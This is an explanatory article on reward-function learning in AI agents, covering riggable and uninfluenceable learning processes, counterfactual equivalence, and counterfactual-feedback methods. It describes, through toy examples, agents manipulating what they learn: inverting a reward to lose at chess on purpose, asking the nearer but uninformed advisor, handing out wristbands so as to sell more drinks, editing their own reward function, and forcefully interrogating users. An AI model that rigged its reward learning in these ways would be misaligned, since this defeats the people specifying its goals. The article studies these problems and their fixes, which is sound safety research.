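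The agent can also make the opposite error. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walks to the mother and back before taking the money, for a reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 by R_B, so the agent gives up 0.4 to hear information it already has, which is worth nothing under Good's theorem.

Unriggability alone isn't enough for the theorem to hold. In Armstrong's symmetrical version of cake or death, the agent preferred not to ask because the answer always favoured the harder option. Under a fixed η, the harder option would be right whether or not the agent asked, so the agent would gain nothing by not asking.

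### The initial-state definition

*Uninfluenceable learning agents* defines the property differently. It uses partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), models in which the environment has a hidden state that changes with the agent's actions and with chance, while the agent sees only observations that depend on the state. The post calls a learning process initial-state determined if uncertainty about the reward function comes only from uncertainty about the initial state s₀:

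P(R | h) = Σ_s f(R | s) · P(s₀ = s | h)

Here f gives a distribution over reward functions for each initial state, much as η does for each environment.

Requiring the initial state to determine the reward function is too narrow, because a fact outside the agent's control may depend on later chance events. In the post's example, the agent can wait for a human to confirm the right reward function or randomise its reward function itself. Both actions give 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a model where the human decides at random after the agent starts waiting, the initial state doesn't contain the decision. But a modeller can add a hidden variable to the initial state that records what the human would decide. The post therefore calls a process uninfluenceable if it is initial-state determined in some *counterfactually equivalent* model.

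Armstrong (2018) makes this precise in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*. Two models are equivalent if an agent can't tell from its actions and observations which one it is in. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents that had the same luck and tried different actions couldn't tell either. Agents have the same luck if they share a table that lists how every chance event would turn out, for each state, action and turn.

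The stronger condition rules out a trick for making an influenceable learning process look uninfluenceable. Suppose the process accepts the agent's own random choice as readily as the human's answer. A modeller could try to make it initial-state determined by letting one hidden variable decide both results. A single agent couldn't detect the change, since each action still gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the original model, however, there is a 1/4 chance that waiting for the human would give 0 and randomising would give 1. With a single hidden variable this never happens, so the models are not counterfactually equivalent. The post concludes that learning from the human alone is uninfluenceable, but learning from either source is not.

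Armstrong proves that, for any finite number of steps, every POMDP has a counterfactually equivalent version in which all the randomness is in the initial state. The construction draws every random outcome that might be needed at the start and stores them in the hidden state. This can create far more states than necessary. For a model with two actions and four outcomes, it produces 488,281,250 states when eight would be enough. The choice of version doesn't matter for learning, because all of them allow the same learning processes based on the initial state.

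In such a model, each initial state determines the outcome of any sequence of actions, so each one amounts to a deterministic environment in the 2020 paper's sense. The probabilities of the initial states become the prior ξ, f becomes η, and the two formulas are the same.

The 2020 definition of uninfluenceable learning differs from the older one when an environment is itself random. Suppose the only possible environment is one in which the human decides at random after the agent asks. That environment has probability 1 after every history, so the 2020 formula gives the same distribution over reward functions whatever the human says. Learning from the human therefore counts as influenceable until the modeller splits the environment in two, one for each decision. The older definition allows this split automatically and requires it to preserve counterfactuals. The 2020 definition takes the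 environments and the prior as given, and the paper's partial converse uses the freedom to choose them to turn unriggable processes into uninfluenceable ones.

### Uninfluenceable but wrong

Neither definition requires the reward function to depend on what anyone wants. Suppose a coin was tossed before the designers switched the agent on, and under η the correct reward function is R_B if it came up heads and R_D if it came up tails. The agent can't change how the coin landed, so the process is uninfluenceable, and all the results above apply. In the gridworld, the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to find out how the coin landed, the same amount it would give up for the agreeing parents' answer. It would gain nothing from asking the parents unless they had seen the coin.

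η can also assign reward functions to the wrong worlds. In the example where the parents agree, suppose it assigns R_D to the world where both say "banker" and R_B to the world where both say "doctor". A child who asks its father and hears "banker" will then set out to become a doctor. The child learns as much about the world as it would under the sensible assignment and has no more influence over its goal, so a test for influence can't distinguish the two. Even the sensible assignment depends on the parents being right about what the child should do.

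A commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* points out that inverse reinforcement learning already treats a person's values as a fact about the initial state. The commenter imagines an optimist who asks why anyone would do otherwise, and a pessimist who answers that people's ultimate values don't exist at the start because people construct them later through reflection. On the pessimist's view, a system that assumes those values were there all along would be uninfluenceable but would learn the wrong ones. Another commenter objects that the values are already implicit in the algorithm the person's brain runs, although that algorithm has several inconsistent interpretations and someone has to decide which is most natural.

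## Unriggable processes that can still be manipulated

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process may learn the wrong goal, but it can't choose which goal it learns. An unriggable process only prevents the agent from changing the average of the goals it might learn, so the agent may still be able to choose which goal it learns in which circumstances.

In the child example, the four environments BB, BD, DB and DD now each have probability 1/4. Each parent will say "banker" with probability 1/2, so the expected reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2 whichever parent the child asks, and the process is unriggable.

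Armstrong and colleagues show by contradiction that the process is influenceable. They assume that some η, which assigns reward functions to environments, reproduces what the child learns.

1. If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and it gives R_B a probability of 1. So

   ½ · (P(R_B | η, BB) + P(R_B | η, BD)) = 1

   Two probabilities can average 1 only if both are 1, so P(R_B | η, BD) = 1.

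2. If the father says "doctor", the child is equally likely to be in BD or DD, and it gives R_D a probability of 1. By the same reasoning, P(R_D | η, BD) = 1, which leaves R_B a probability of 0 in BD.

The environment BD would have to give R_B a probability of both 1 and 0, so there is no such η.

In BD and DB, the child's career depends on which parent it asks. It can't use this to favour banking, because it doesn't know which of the two environments it is in. But it can choose a parent for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. In *Reward function learning the learning process*, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant whether it should cook or wash. The infant answers at random, and the robot takes the first answer as final. The process is unriggable, but the robot still asks the infant because the infant is one square closer. When all four environments are equally likely,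 the gridworld agent prefers the father for the same reason.

*Uninfluenceable learning agents* attributes this manipulation to agents that randomise their own preferences when the real learning process is slow or incomplete. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if it knows which of two goals is right and 0.5 if it has to act while undecided. Waiting for a person's answer reduces the reward by 0.2, so the agent can expect 0.8 by waiting. If its learning process also accepts the result of a coin that the agent tosses itself, it can get 1 immediately. Its average goal is the same either way. *Learning and manipulating learning* says that the agent can't change the expectation of its reward function but might be able to change the variance.

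### Choosing to lose at chess

The 2020 paper gives a more striking example, in which an agent is about to play chess and a coin toss decides its side. On heads, the agent plays white and its reward function is R_W, which gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black and its reward function is 1 − R_W. Before the toss, the agent can do nothing or invert the reward, which swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

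| Action | Coin | Side the agent plays | Reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Heads | White | R_W |
| Do nothing | Tails | Black | 1 − R_W |
| Invert | Heads | White | 1 − R_W |
| Invert | Tails | Black | R_W |

If the agent does nothing, it gets R_W when the coin lands heads. If it inverts, it gets R_W when the coin lands tails. In both cases, R_W and 1 − R_W each have probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent will invert, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

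Suppose the agent wins 70% of the games it tries to win, loses the rest, and can always lose deliberately. Doing nothing is then worth 0.7, and inverting is worth 1. Under R_W alone, however, both policies average 0.5. If the agent does nothing, white wins 70% of games after heads and 30% after tails. If it inverts, white loses every game after heads and wins every game after tails. The gain comes entirely from pairing each reward function with the side from which it is easier to satisfy.

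A designer who compared policies by each reward function separately would therefore miss the problem here, and might also find fault with a good policy. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or find out which of two equally likely reward functions is correct and pursue that one at the expense of the other. If the correct one then gives 1 and the other −2, each has an expected value of −0.5. Staying idle therefore has a higher expected value under both reward functions, although the agent should plainly find out which one is correct and pursue it.

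Rohin Shah gives an everyday version of the chess problem in the Alignment Newsletter. A student, Sandra, has to learn a project's deadline from her teacher. She could manipulate the teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, without changing how often each occurs.

Armstrong's symmetrical version of cake or death had the same structure, and the chess player example would also violate the condition he proposed in 2015 to deal with it. That condition has to hold given any fact, but it fails given that the coin lands heads, because the agent's decision to invert then moves the probability of R_W from 1 to 0.

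### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Despite these examples, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse to the result that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. Theorem 4 says that if ρ is unriggable for the prior ξ, there is another process ρ′ and another prior ξ′, on a possibly different set of environments, such that:

- ξ′ gives every observation the same probability as ξ does, after every history and action;
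- e_ρ′(hₙ) = e_ρ(hₙ) for every complete history hₙ;
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which the agent's actions completely determine what it observes. An agent's behaviour depends only on the probabilities of histories and on its expected reward function, so an agent with ρ′ and ξ′ behaves exactly like one with ρ and ξ.

The theorem is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that the converse holds whenever the set of environments is large enough. The theorem replaces ρ with ρ′, and sometimes no choice of environments avoids this. For example, the earlier process with four reward functions is influenceable on any set of environments, so only the averages of ρ and ρ′ can match.

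The theorem is plausible because there are so many deterministic environments. Each is a lookup table that lists the next observation for every sequence of actions. With two actions and two observations, a single step gives four histories and four tables. Two steps give 16 histories and 64 tables, and three steps give 64 histories and 16,384 tables. A designer who can assign a reward function to every table has plenty of freedom to match the average required after each history.

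The proof builds the tables one step at a time:

1. Fill in each entry at random, using the probability that ξ gives to that observation after the actions and observations leading up to it. Draw the entries for different action sequences independently. This gives every table a probability, and those probabilities are the new prior ξ′.
2. Start every table with the agent's initial goal, e_ρ(h₀, ξ).
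3. For every entry, work out how far the observation would move the agent's goal:

   τ(hao) = e_ρ(hao, ξ) − e_ρ(h, ξ)

4. Add up the shifts from all the entries in the table, including those for actions the agent will never take. The reward function for the table is the initial goal plus this sum.

After the history hₙ, the agent knows the entries along its own path. Each shift starts where the previous one ended, so together they change the initial goal into e_ρ(hₙ). The remaining entries describe what would have followed other actions, and the agent has learnt nothing about them. Because ρ is unriggable, the shifts for any one action average zero, so these entries add nothing to the expectation. The agent's expected reward function is therefore e_ρ(hₙ), as the theorem requires.

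### Checking the parents

In the parent example, the initial goal is (R_B + R_D)/2. Hearing "banker" from either parent shifts it by (R_B − R_D)/2, and hearing "doctor" shifts it by the same amount in the opposite direction. In BB, both parents would say "banker", so the construction adds the "banker" shift twice.

| Environment | Reward function assigned | Reward on every history |
|---|---|---|
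| BB | (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D | 14.5 |
| BD | (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D | 5.5 |
| DB | (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | (3/2)R_D − (1/2)R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average is

½ · ((3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D) + ½ · ((1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D) = R_B

as it should be. In numbers, 14.5 and 5.5 average 10. If she says "doctor", the average of 5.5 and −3.5 is 1.

So the child behaves as if it were learning a fact about its environment, but nobody proposed the reward functions it is supposedly learning about. In BB, the correct reward function subtracts half of R_D, so it penalizes the child for being a good doctor. Armstrong and colleagues note that 2R_B for BB, 2R_D for DD and zero for the other two would work equally well. More generally, any reward function Z will do for BD and DB, as long as BB gets 2R_B − Z and DD gets 2R_D − Z. Even if Z rewarded the child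 for becoming an astronaut, the child would still take the career advice of whichever parent it asked.

The construction can also spoil a process that was already uninfluenceable, such as the child's original process when the parents are sure to agree. Each parent still says "banker" with probability 1/2, but the construction draws their answers independently, so it brings back BD and DB and produces the same table as above.

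### Impossible coins

The parent example needed no new environments, because the child never hears from the parent it didn't ask. When the agent sees more, the original environments may not be enough. In a variant in the paper's appendix, the parents write down their answers, the child picks a parent, and both answers are then revealed. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father wrote "doctor", the child knows it is in BD. It learns R_B if it picked its mother and R_D if it picked its father, so no single reward function works for BD, even on average. Armstrong and colleagues add twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the 16 environments has probability 1/16, and the effects of the impossible ones cancel out, so the probability of each observation stays the same.

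The chess example works in the same way. Each environment has a two-letter name, which gives how the coin lands if the agent does nothing and then if it inverts. How a normal coin lands doesn't depend on that choice, so only HH and TT are possible. In HH, the agent gets R_W if it does nothing and 1 − R_W if it inverts, so no single reward function fits HH. The construction adds HT and TH and gives all four environments a probability of 1/4.

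The agent's initial goal is an even mixture of R_W and 1 − R_W, which gives a reward of 1/2 whoever wins. Seeing heads after doing nothing shifts the goal by R_W − 1/2, and so does seeing tails after inverting. The other two results shift it by 1/2 − R_W. The agent learns nothing more about its goal from the moves of the game, so they add no shifts.

| Environment | Coin if the agent does nothing | Coin if it inverts | Reward function assigned |
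|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Heads | Heads | 1/2 |
| TT | Tails | Tails | 1/2 |
| HT | Heads | Tails | 2R_W − 1/2 |
| TH | Tails | Heads | 3/2 − 2R_W |

If the agent does nothing and sees heads, it is in HH or HT, and the average of 1/2 and 2R_W − 1/2 is R_W. If it inverts and sees heads, it is in HH or TH, and the average is 1 − R_W. The substitute process therefore agrees with the original after every history. In the two environments that could exist, the agent gets 1/2 however the game goes. The game affects its reward only in the two impossible environments, where its decision to invert changes how the coin lands.

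The odd reward functions are avoidable in this case. Give HT and TH a probability of 1/2 each, and drop HH and TT. The coin still lands heads half the time after either action, and the original process is now uninfluenceable as it stands, with R_W correct in HT and 1 − R_W correct in TH. The same trick works whenever no policy can change the probability of any single reward function. Create one environment μ_R for each reward function R, with

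P(o | ha, μ_R) = P(o | ha, ξ) · P(R | hao, ρ) / P(R | h, ρ)

where the probabilities of R after unfinished histories are the ones the agent expects to end up with. Each environment favours the observations that count as evidence for its own reward function, and Bayes' rule then gives back exactly the probabilities in ρ. For the child with four equally likely environments, this leaves only the two in which the parents agree. This is the ghost from the earlier example, which speaks through whichever parent the child asks.

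### Whether the equivalence is reassuring

If we describe the chess player using HT and TH, it seems to do nothing wrong. Its goal is fixed from the start, and inverting only changes which side it plays. In HT, white is supposed to win, and the agent can pursue this by playing white well or black badly, so it would be sensible to choose whichever is easier. If we describe the same agent using an ordinary coin, it is tampering with its reward function so that it can lose on purpose. Under both descriptions, it sees the same observations with the same probabilities and makes the same moves.

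The two descriptions differ in what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. *Counterfactuals on POMDP* uses what a history has revealed about the hidden state at some earlier time to define how likely another course of events would have been from there. Suppose the agent does nothing and sees heads. The probability that the coin would have landed heads if the agent had inverted is 1 for a coin that the agent can't affect, 1/2 in the model with four environments, and 0 in the model with only HT and TH. Theorem 4 doesn't require any of these probabilities to match between models. The definition in *Uninfluenceable learning agents* does, since it only allows a modeller to switch to a counterfactually equivalent model, so the chess process stays influenceable under that definition.

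Shah suggests that Sandra's scheme would probably also count as uninfluenceable, depending on the exact formalisation. It does if the formalisation allows worlds in which manipulating the teacher changes how hard the project is. But if the difficulty is already fixed, and the teacher would have set a late deadline for an easy project, Sandra's manipulation changes the deadline, so no η can assign a single deadline to that world.

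So an equivalent uninfluenceable process shouldn't reassure a designer by itself. By Theorem 4, every unriggable process has one, including the chess player's, and the chess player still inverts its reward. The equivalence is informative only if the designer would accept the uninfluenceable process's environments as a description of the real situation and its reward functions as candidates for what people want. A designer could accept parents who settled the question beforehand, but not a coin that reacts to the agent's choice.

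A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning* worries that if an agent can clearly influence its reward function in practice, a prior that denies this may rest on strange assumptions about the world, which could make the agent unsafe or very inefficient. The reader tried to construct a toy example but found none that clarified the matter. The impossible coins come close to such an example. Believing in them does no harm as long as the agent sees only the result of the action it took, because the predictions are the same. The belief starts to matter when the agent gets evidence about how the coin would land regardless of its action.

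### A hint about the coin

Such evidence also makes an unriggable process riggable. In *Reward function learning the learning process*, the robot is told what the adult will say. As with the levers, no single estimate of its goal then matches both what it can expect to learn from the adult and what it can expect to learn from the infant. The process is now riggable, although the rule for learning from answers hasn't changed.

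In the chess example, a weak hint is enough. Suppose the agent receives a prediction of the coin toss before choosing whether to invert, and the prediction is right 60% of the time, whichever way the coin lands. If the prediction is "heads", the agent's prospects are as follows.

| Action | Probability of R_W | Expected reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.2R_W |
| Invert | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.2R_W |

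The two expected reward functions differ, so the process is riggable. After "tails", the two rows swap. The agent can exploit this before the hint arrives by planning to invert only if it hears "tails", which gives R_W an overall probability of 0.6. Planning to invert only after "heads" gives 0.4. If the hint is right with probability r, the agent can set the probability of R_W anywhere between r and 1 − r, so any hint better or worse than chance gives it some control.

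Theorem 4's equivalence fails at the same point. An uninfluenceable process stays unriggable when the agent learns more about its environment, but the original process has just become riggable, so the two can no longer have the same expected reward function after every history. The substitute matched the original only for an agent with no information about the coin.

This hint doesn't change how the chess player behaves, since it could already guarantee a reward of 1 by inverting and losing. A hint can change the child's behavior, though. Suppose the child finds a note suggesting that its mother will say "banker" with probability 0.6, while its father's answer remains an even chance. Asking her is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, compared with 5.5 for asking him, so the child asks its mother because she is more likely to say "banker".

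Not every hint makes the process riggable. Learning how likely the parents are to agree would leave BD and DB equally probable, so the process would remain unriggable. But that equality is a coincidence, and most information about one parent alone would upset it. The definition of unriggability covers every observation in the designer's model, but not those the designer left out, such as a diary or a glimpse of the coin. A proof that relies on a symmetrical prior may therefore fail once the agent is in use.

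If a process stays unriggable whatever hint the agent gets about its environment, however, it is uninfluenceable on average without any impossible environments. Suppose the environments are deterministic and someone tells the agent exactly which one it is in. Each plan then leads to one known history, so the process can be unriggable only if all those histories have the same expected reward function. We can assign that function to the environment. All environments consistent with a given history then have the same function, so averaging over them gives the expected reward function the process assigns to that history.

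A designer could use this as a test by picking an environment, following each possible plan to its end, and checking whether the learned reward changes. The chess process fails in HH, where doing nothing leads to R_W and inverting leads to 1 − R_W. *Reward function learning the learning process* argues that any process involving human feedback will generally be influenceable and riggable, because the agent's actions affect what people tell it. It still accepts a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, and recommends research on measuring and controlling it.

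## Learning what the feedback would have been

When people give an agent feedback while it acts, its actions can change what they tell it. A designer can remove this influence by having the agent learn what people would have told it if it had followed some fixed policy, called the default policy. The agent's actual actions can't change what would have happened under the default policy.

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with an envelope that holds a reward function. If the designers tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because the agent can't change the past. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will hold in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the note itself. They could instead tell it to maximise the reward function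 that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on, which makes the process uninfluenceable again. The agent can still forge a note, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the person would have written.

The note in the real envelope is still evidence of what the person would have written without the agent. If the agent doesn't interfere, the two notes will probably be much the same, so it has a reason to leave the person alone. If it can work out early what the person would have written, it no longer needs the envelope.

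### Making any learning process uninfluenceable

The construction starts from any learning process ρ, however riggable, and a default policy π₀. In each environment μ, the default policy leads to complete histories with known probabilities, and ρ gives a distribution over reward functions for each of those histories. Averaging over the histories gives

P(R | η₀, μ) = Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | π₀, μ) · P(R | hₙ, ρ)

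This is the probability that the agent would have learnt R in μ by following π₀. It depends only on the environment, so η₀ can serve as the η in the definition of an uninfluenceable process. This gives a new learning process, ρ₀.

The policy the agent actually follows does not appear in η₀, and the agent's actual history counts only as evidence about which environment it is in. So ρ₀ is uninfluenceable, and therefore unriggable, for any ρ.

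With a prior of 0.4 on BD, 0.1 on DB, and 0.25 each on BB and DD, a child that took the first answer as final could expect to become a banker with probability 0.65 by asking its mother or 0.35 by asking its father. If the default policy is to ask the mother, the right reward function is R_B in BB and BD, and R_D in DB and DD. The father's answer is then only a weak clue to what the mother would say. If the child asks its father and hears "banker", the probability of R_B becomes 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. If it hears "doctor", the probability becomes 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these average 0.65, the same as if the child asked its mother.

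If the environment is deterministic and the agent follows the default policy, it learns the same thing it would have learned from ρ. If a person decides at random after the agent asks, the designer first has to split the environment into separate environments, one for each possible decision, as in the earlier discussion of initial states.

### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning on the gridworld from the earlier examples. The board is four squares wide and three high, with the father at the western end of the middle row and the mother at the eastern end. As before, the agent gets 10 for the money under R_B and 1 for the stethoscope under R_D, and it loses 0.1 each turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall, or after ten steps.

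The "standard" agent gives each reward function a probability of 1/2 until it hears an answer, and it takes the first answer as final. The "counterfactual" agent has a default policy of moving east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into the wall, so it treats the reward function that the mother would name as the right one.

The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning. Each agent's state combined one of 12 squares with one of three beliefs (certainly R_B, certainly R_D, or evenly divided between them), giving 36 states. The agents explored at a rate of 0.1, and their learning rate was 1/n, where n was the number of times the agent had taken that action in that state. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The table gives the value of the best policy each agent learnt, along with the standard agent's true score, which takes the mother's word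 as correct.

| What the agent knows at the start | Standard agent's plan | Value by its own estimate | True score | Counterfactual agent's plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Take the money | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Take the stethoscope | 0.9 |
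| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | Ask the mother and obey | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 |

In the first two cases, the standard agent makes the errors described earlier, asking a pointless question in one and refusing to ask in the other. The counterfactual agent avoids both errors. It already knows what the mother would say, so it adopts her answer without visiting her.

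In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents agree half the time, and when they do, the agent averages 5.2. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent learns nothing useful from the father, so it makes the longer trip to the mother. Both agents learnt slowly here. For the counterfactual agent, asking the mother is worth only 0.1 more than going straight for the money.

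When the parents are sure to agree, the father's answer reveals what the mother would say. The two learning processes are then the same, and both agents ask the nearer parent.

The mother's word is correct only because Armstrong and colleagues stipulate it, so they score the counterfactual agent by its own learning process. The third result depends entirely on that stipulation. If the father were the authority, the standard agent's true score would be 5.2 and the counterfactual agent's would be 2.25. The first two results don't depend on which parent is right. The pointless trip lowers the score by 0.4 under either reward function, and when the agent refused to ask, both parents would have said "doctor".

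The experiment also doesn't test whether an agent can work out what feedback it would have received. The researchers reduced the counterfactual to a simple rule, "do what the mother would say", and put the mother on the board where the agent could ask her.

### The robot that hands out wristbands

In another example, the agent could carry out its default policy, but doing so would have a drawback. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert where half of the customers are too young to drink. At the door, the robot can give a customer a wristband marking them as an adult, refuse one, or ask for ID. It can judge by looks whether the customer is old enough, and is right two-thirds of the time. If it doesn't ask for ID, there is a 1% chance that a human will check the customer afterwards and correct any mistake.

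The robot loses 1 point for each ID it asks to see and 1 for each mistake that a human corrects. Later, it works at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving a customer with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a customer without one.

Each part of this reward makes sense by itself. If the robot were rewarded only for its work at the door, it would give wristbands to the customers who look old enough. If it were rewarded only for its work at the bar, and someone else had handed out the wristbands, it would serve the customers who have them. But a robot that maximises the total reward gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks.

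| Policy at the door | Expected penalties | Expected reward at the bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give wristbands to customers who look old enough | 1/300 | 1/2 | about 0.50 |
| Give everyone a wristband | 1/200 | 199/200 | 0.99 |

Under the second policy, 99% of the under-age customers get a drink. The robot wouldn't ask for ID even if asking carried no penalty, because an ID check can only reduce the number of wristbands.

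The *policy counterfactual* replaces the question "does this customer have a wristband?" with "would this customer have a wristband if the robot always checked ID?". The answer to the second question is yes if and only if the customer is old enough. The robot's reward for serving a drink therefore depends on the customer's age, which the robot can't change by handing out wristbands.

Checking every ID would be a bad policy, with an expected total of −1. The robot would lose 1 on every customer at the door, and asking for ID at the bar makes it serve drinks at random in this model. But the robot only has to predict the result of the ID check at the door. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that its best policy is now to give wristbands and drinks to the customers it believes are old enough.

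The robot still makes many mistakes. It relies on appearance, so about a third of the under-age customers get a drink and about a third of the adults don't. Asking for ID would prevent both kinds of mistake, and the counterfactual removes the robot's reason to avoid learning a customer's age. But the robot still doesn't ask, because the information would raise its expected reward by only 1/3 and asking lowers it by 1. If asking lowered it by less than 1/3, the robot would ask everyone.

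### Giving people real control

Under the policy counterfactual, a real wristband is only a clue to the customer's age. The robot would serve someone who looked old enough even if it had refused them a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider the method unsuitable when people want to use the wristband to control the robot.

Their alternative, the *causal counterfactual*, relies on the rare human checks. If a human has checked the customer at the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving a customer who is old enough and loses 1 for serving one who is too young. Otherwise, nothing the robot does at the bar affects its reward.

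The robot notices a human's check only when it has made a mistake, so it usually can't tell whether a customer has been checked. It therefore acts on what would be true if the customer had been. A checked customer who still has a wristband must be old enough, since the human would otherwise have removed it. Serving anyone with a wristband can therefore earn the robot reward with no risk of losing any. For a customer who looks old enough and still has the wristband the robot gave them, the expected gain is 2/299. By the same reasoning, serving a customer without a wristband can only reduce the robot's reward.

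At the door, the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, because in the cases that count at the bar, the human corrects the wristband whatever the robot did. Only the penalty for mistakes affects the robot's choice, so it gives wristbands to the customers who look old enough.

The two methods lead to the same behaviour as long as the robot follows its best policy. They differ if someone gets the "wrong" wristband for some other reason, such as an error by the robot.

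| Customer at the bar | Policy counterfactual | Causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Looks too young but has a wristband | Refuses | Serves |
| Looks old enough but has no wristband | Serves | Refuses |

In general, the causal counterfactual needs two substitute events that the agent can't rig, one for each possible state of the wristband. The probability of each substitute must be no higher than the lowest probability that any policy could give to the state it stands for. Each must also be independent of the reward attached to it, and the agent must never be able to rule out both. If these conditions hold, then once the wristband's state is settled, the agent acts just as if it were maximising the reward for that state.

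These conditions make the human checks essential. If the robot learnt that nobody had checked a particular customer, serving and refusing would both be worth nothing, so it would have no reason to prefer either. If it could influence whom the human checked, the substitutes would be riggable, and it could arrange for the human to check more adults.

The causal counterfactual also weakens the robot's incentive to be accurate. Asking for ID can only save it from a penalty that it expects one time in 300, so it would ask only if asking reduced its reward by less than 1/300. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a variant in which the robot's rewards and penalties count only if a human checks the customer, so the robot behaves as if a human always checks. The reward lost by asking then also counts only 1% of the time, which raises the threshold back to 1/3.

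### Choosing the default policy

The formula for η₀ makes the learning process uninfluenceable whatever the default policy is, so the proof doesn't help in choosing a good one. In the wristband example, if the default were to give everyone a wristband, an adult would certainly have one and an under-age customer would have one with probability 0.99. The robot would then serve everybody, including a customer whom a human had just found to be too young. If the default were to refuse everyone a wristband, even an adult would have one with probability only 0.01, and the robot would serve nobody.

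The earlier chess example shows the same problem. If the agent's default policy is to do nothing before the coin toss, inverting no longer changes its goal, and it plays to win. But if its default policy is to invert, the construction preserves the manipulation, and the agent loses on purpose whichever side it plays.

Doing nothing is a natural default because it approximates a world in which nobody switched the agent on. It works in the envelope example because someone else fills in the envelope. But in the gridworld, an agent that does nothing never hears from either parent, so the original process gives R_B and R_D equal probability. A counterfactual agent with this default would always keep those probabilities. It would take the money even if both parents were certain to say "doctor", which is the same mistake the standard agent made by refusing to ask.

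Another natural default is a policy that only tries to learn. It isn't biased toward any particular answer, but it could be dangerous to carry out, since it would sacrifice anything else for more information. A counterfactual agent avoids some of that danger because it only has to predict what the policy would have learnt. The designer must still specify the policy well, because a bad one might involve pressuring people, and the answers they would have given under pressure are a poor guide to what they want.

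*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls the default a "safe" policy and says it should have as little influence as possible on the reward function that people would provide. In the wristband and gridworld examples, the default policy should also lead to useful feedback. These aims can conflict, since asking someone a question influences them. Armstrong and colleagues' algebraic method for making a riggable process unriggable also starts from a default policy, so it still requires choosing one.

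### How well the agent must know the world

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. If its own model differs, they say the designer should use the agent's model to construct the counterfactual. The proof requires the agent's later beliefs to average out to its present ones, which they do only when weighted by the agent's own probabilities. With this counterfactual, an agent with a mistaken model still expects to gain nothing by steering what it learns, but it may pursue the wrong goal.

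In the gridworld, suppose the counterfactual agent is sure that its parents agree, when their answers are in fact independent. It asks the father, treats his answer as a reliable guide to the mother's, and expects a reward of 5.2. According to the mother's answer, its average reward is only 2.45. This is the same loss the standard agent suffered, even though the counterfactual agent never tried to influence its goal.

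Such a mistake can also be hard to discover, because once the agent is on, nobody can observe the note a person would have written if the agent had stayed off. A designer can get direct evidence only by sometimes leaving the agent off and seeing what the person writes. Some question-answering systems similarly create the counterfactual situation by occasionally hiding their answers from everyone.

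Everitt and colleagues describe how an agent could do the calculation. To evaluate a possible policy, it first predicts what would happen and how people would update its reward function. From these predictions and its past, it infers what those people really want. It then imagines having followed the safe policy from the start, and predicts how the same people would have updated the reward function. Finally, it scores the events it first predicted by the reward function from the imagined history. It has to repeat this for every policy it considers, preferably many times, so the method can require a lot of computation.

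In the paper's example, a robot starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks over diamonds. The robot can visit a user, who will correct the function, or it can change the function on its own. A standard agent changes the function to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both. The counterfactual agent has a safe policy of going to the user and staying there. If it already understands how the user makes corrections, it can predict the correction and collect diamonds.

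The robot must have learnt how the user behaves, and that behaviour must be the same in the real and imagined histories. Everitt and colleagues see learning this behaviour as an advantage over methods in which the designer has to specify how people's feedback depends on what they want. An agent that can observe how people update its reward function may be able to learn that relationship for itself. But their pseudo-code still requires a prior over what people might want and a model of how they would respond in each case, which someone has to supply or find a way for the agent to learn.

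An agent could also improve its model through harmful investigation. Everitt and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, a counterfactual agent has only one reason to affect its real reward function, which is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Wanting more information is usually desirable, but they warn that an agent could forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The construction stops the agent from choosing its counterfactual reward function, but a designer must find some other way to limit how the agent investigates it.

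### When the feedback would have been poor

Predicting the feedback perfectly does not correct flaws in it. If the person would have left the envelope empty or written a hasty note, the agent's goal is whatever the original process would have derived from that. If the person changes their mind after seeing what the agent does, the agent treats their new opinion only as evidence about what they would have written.

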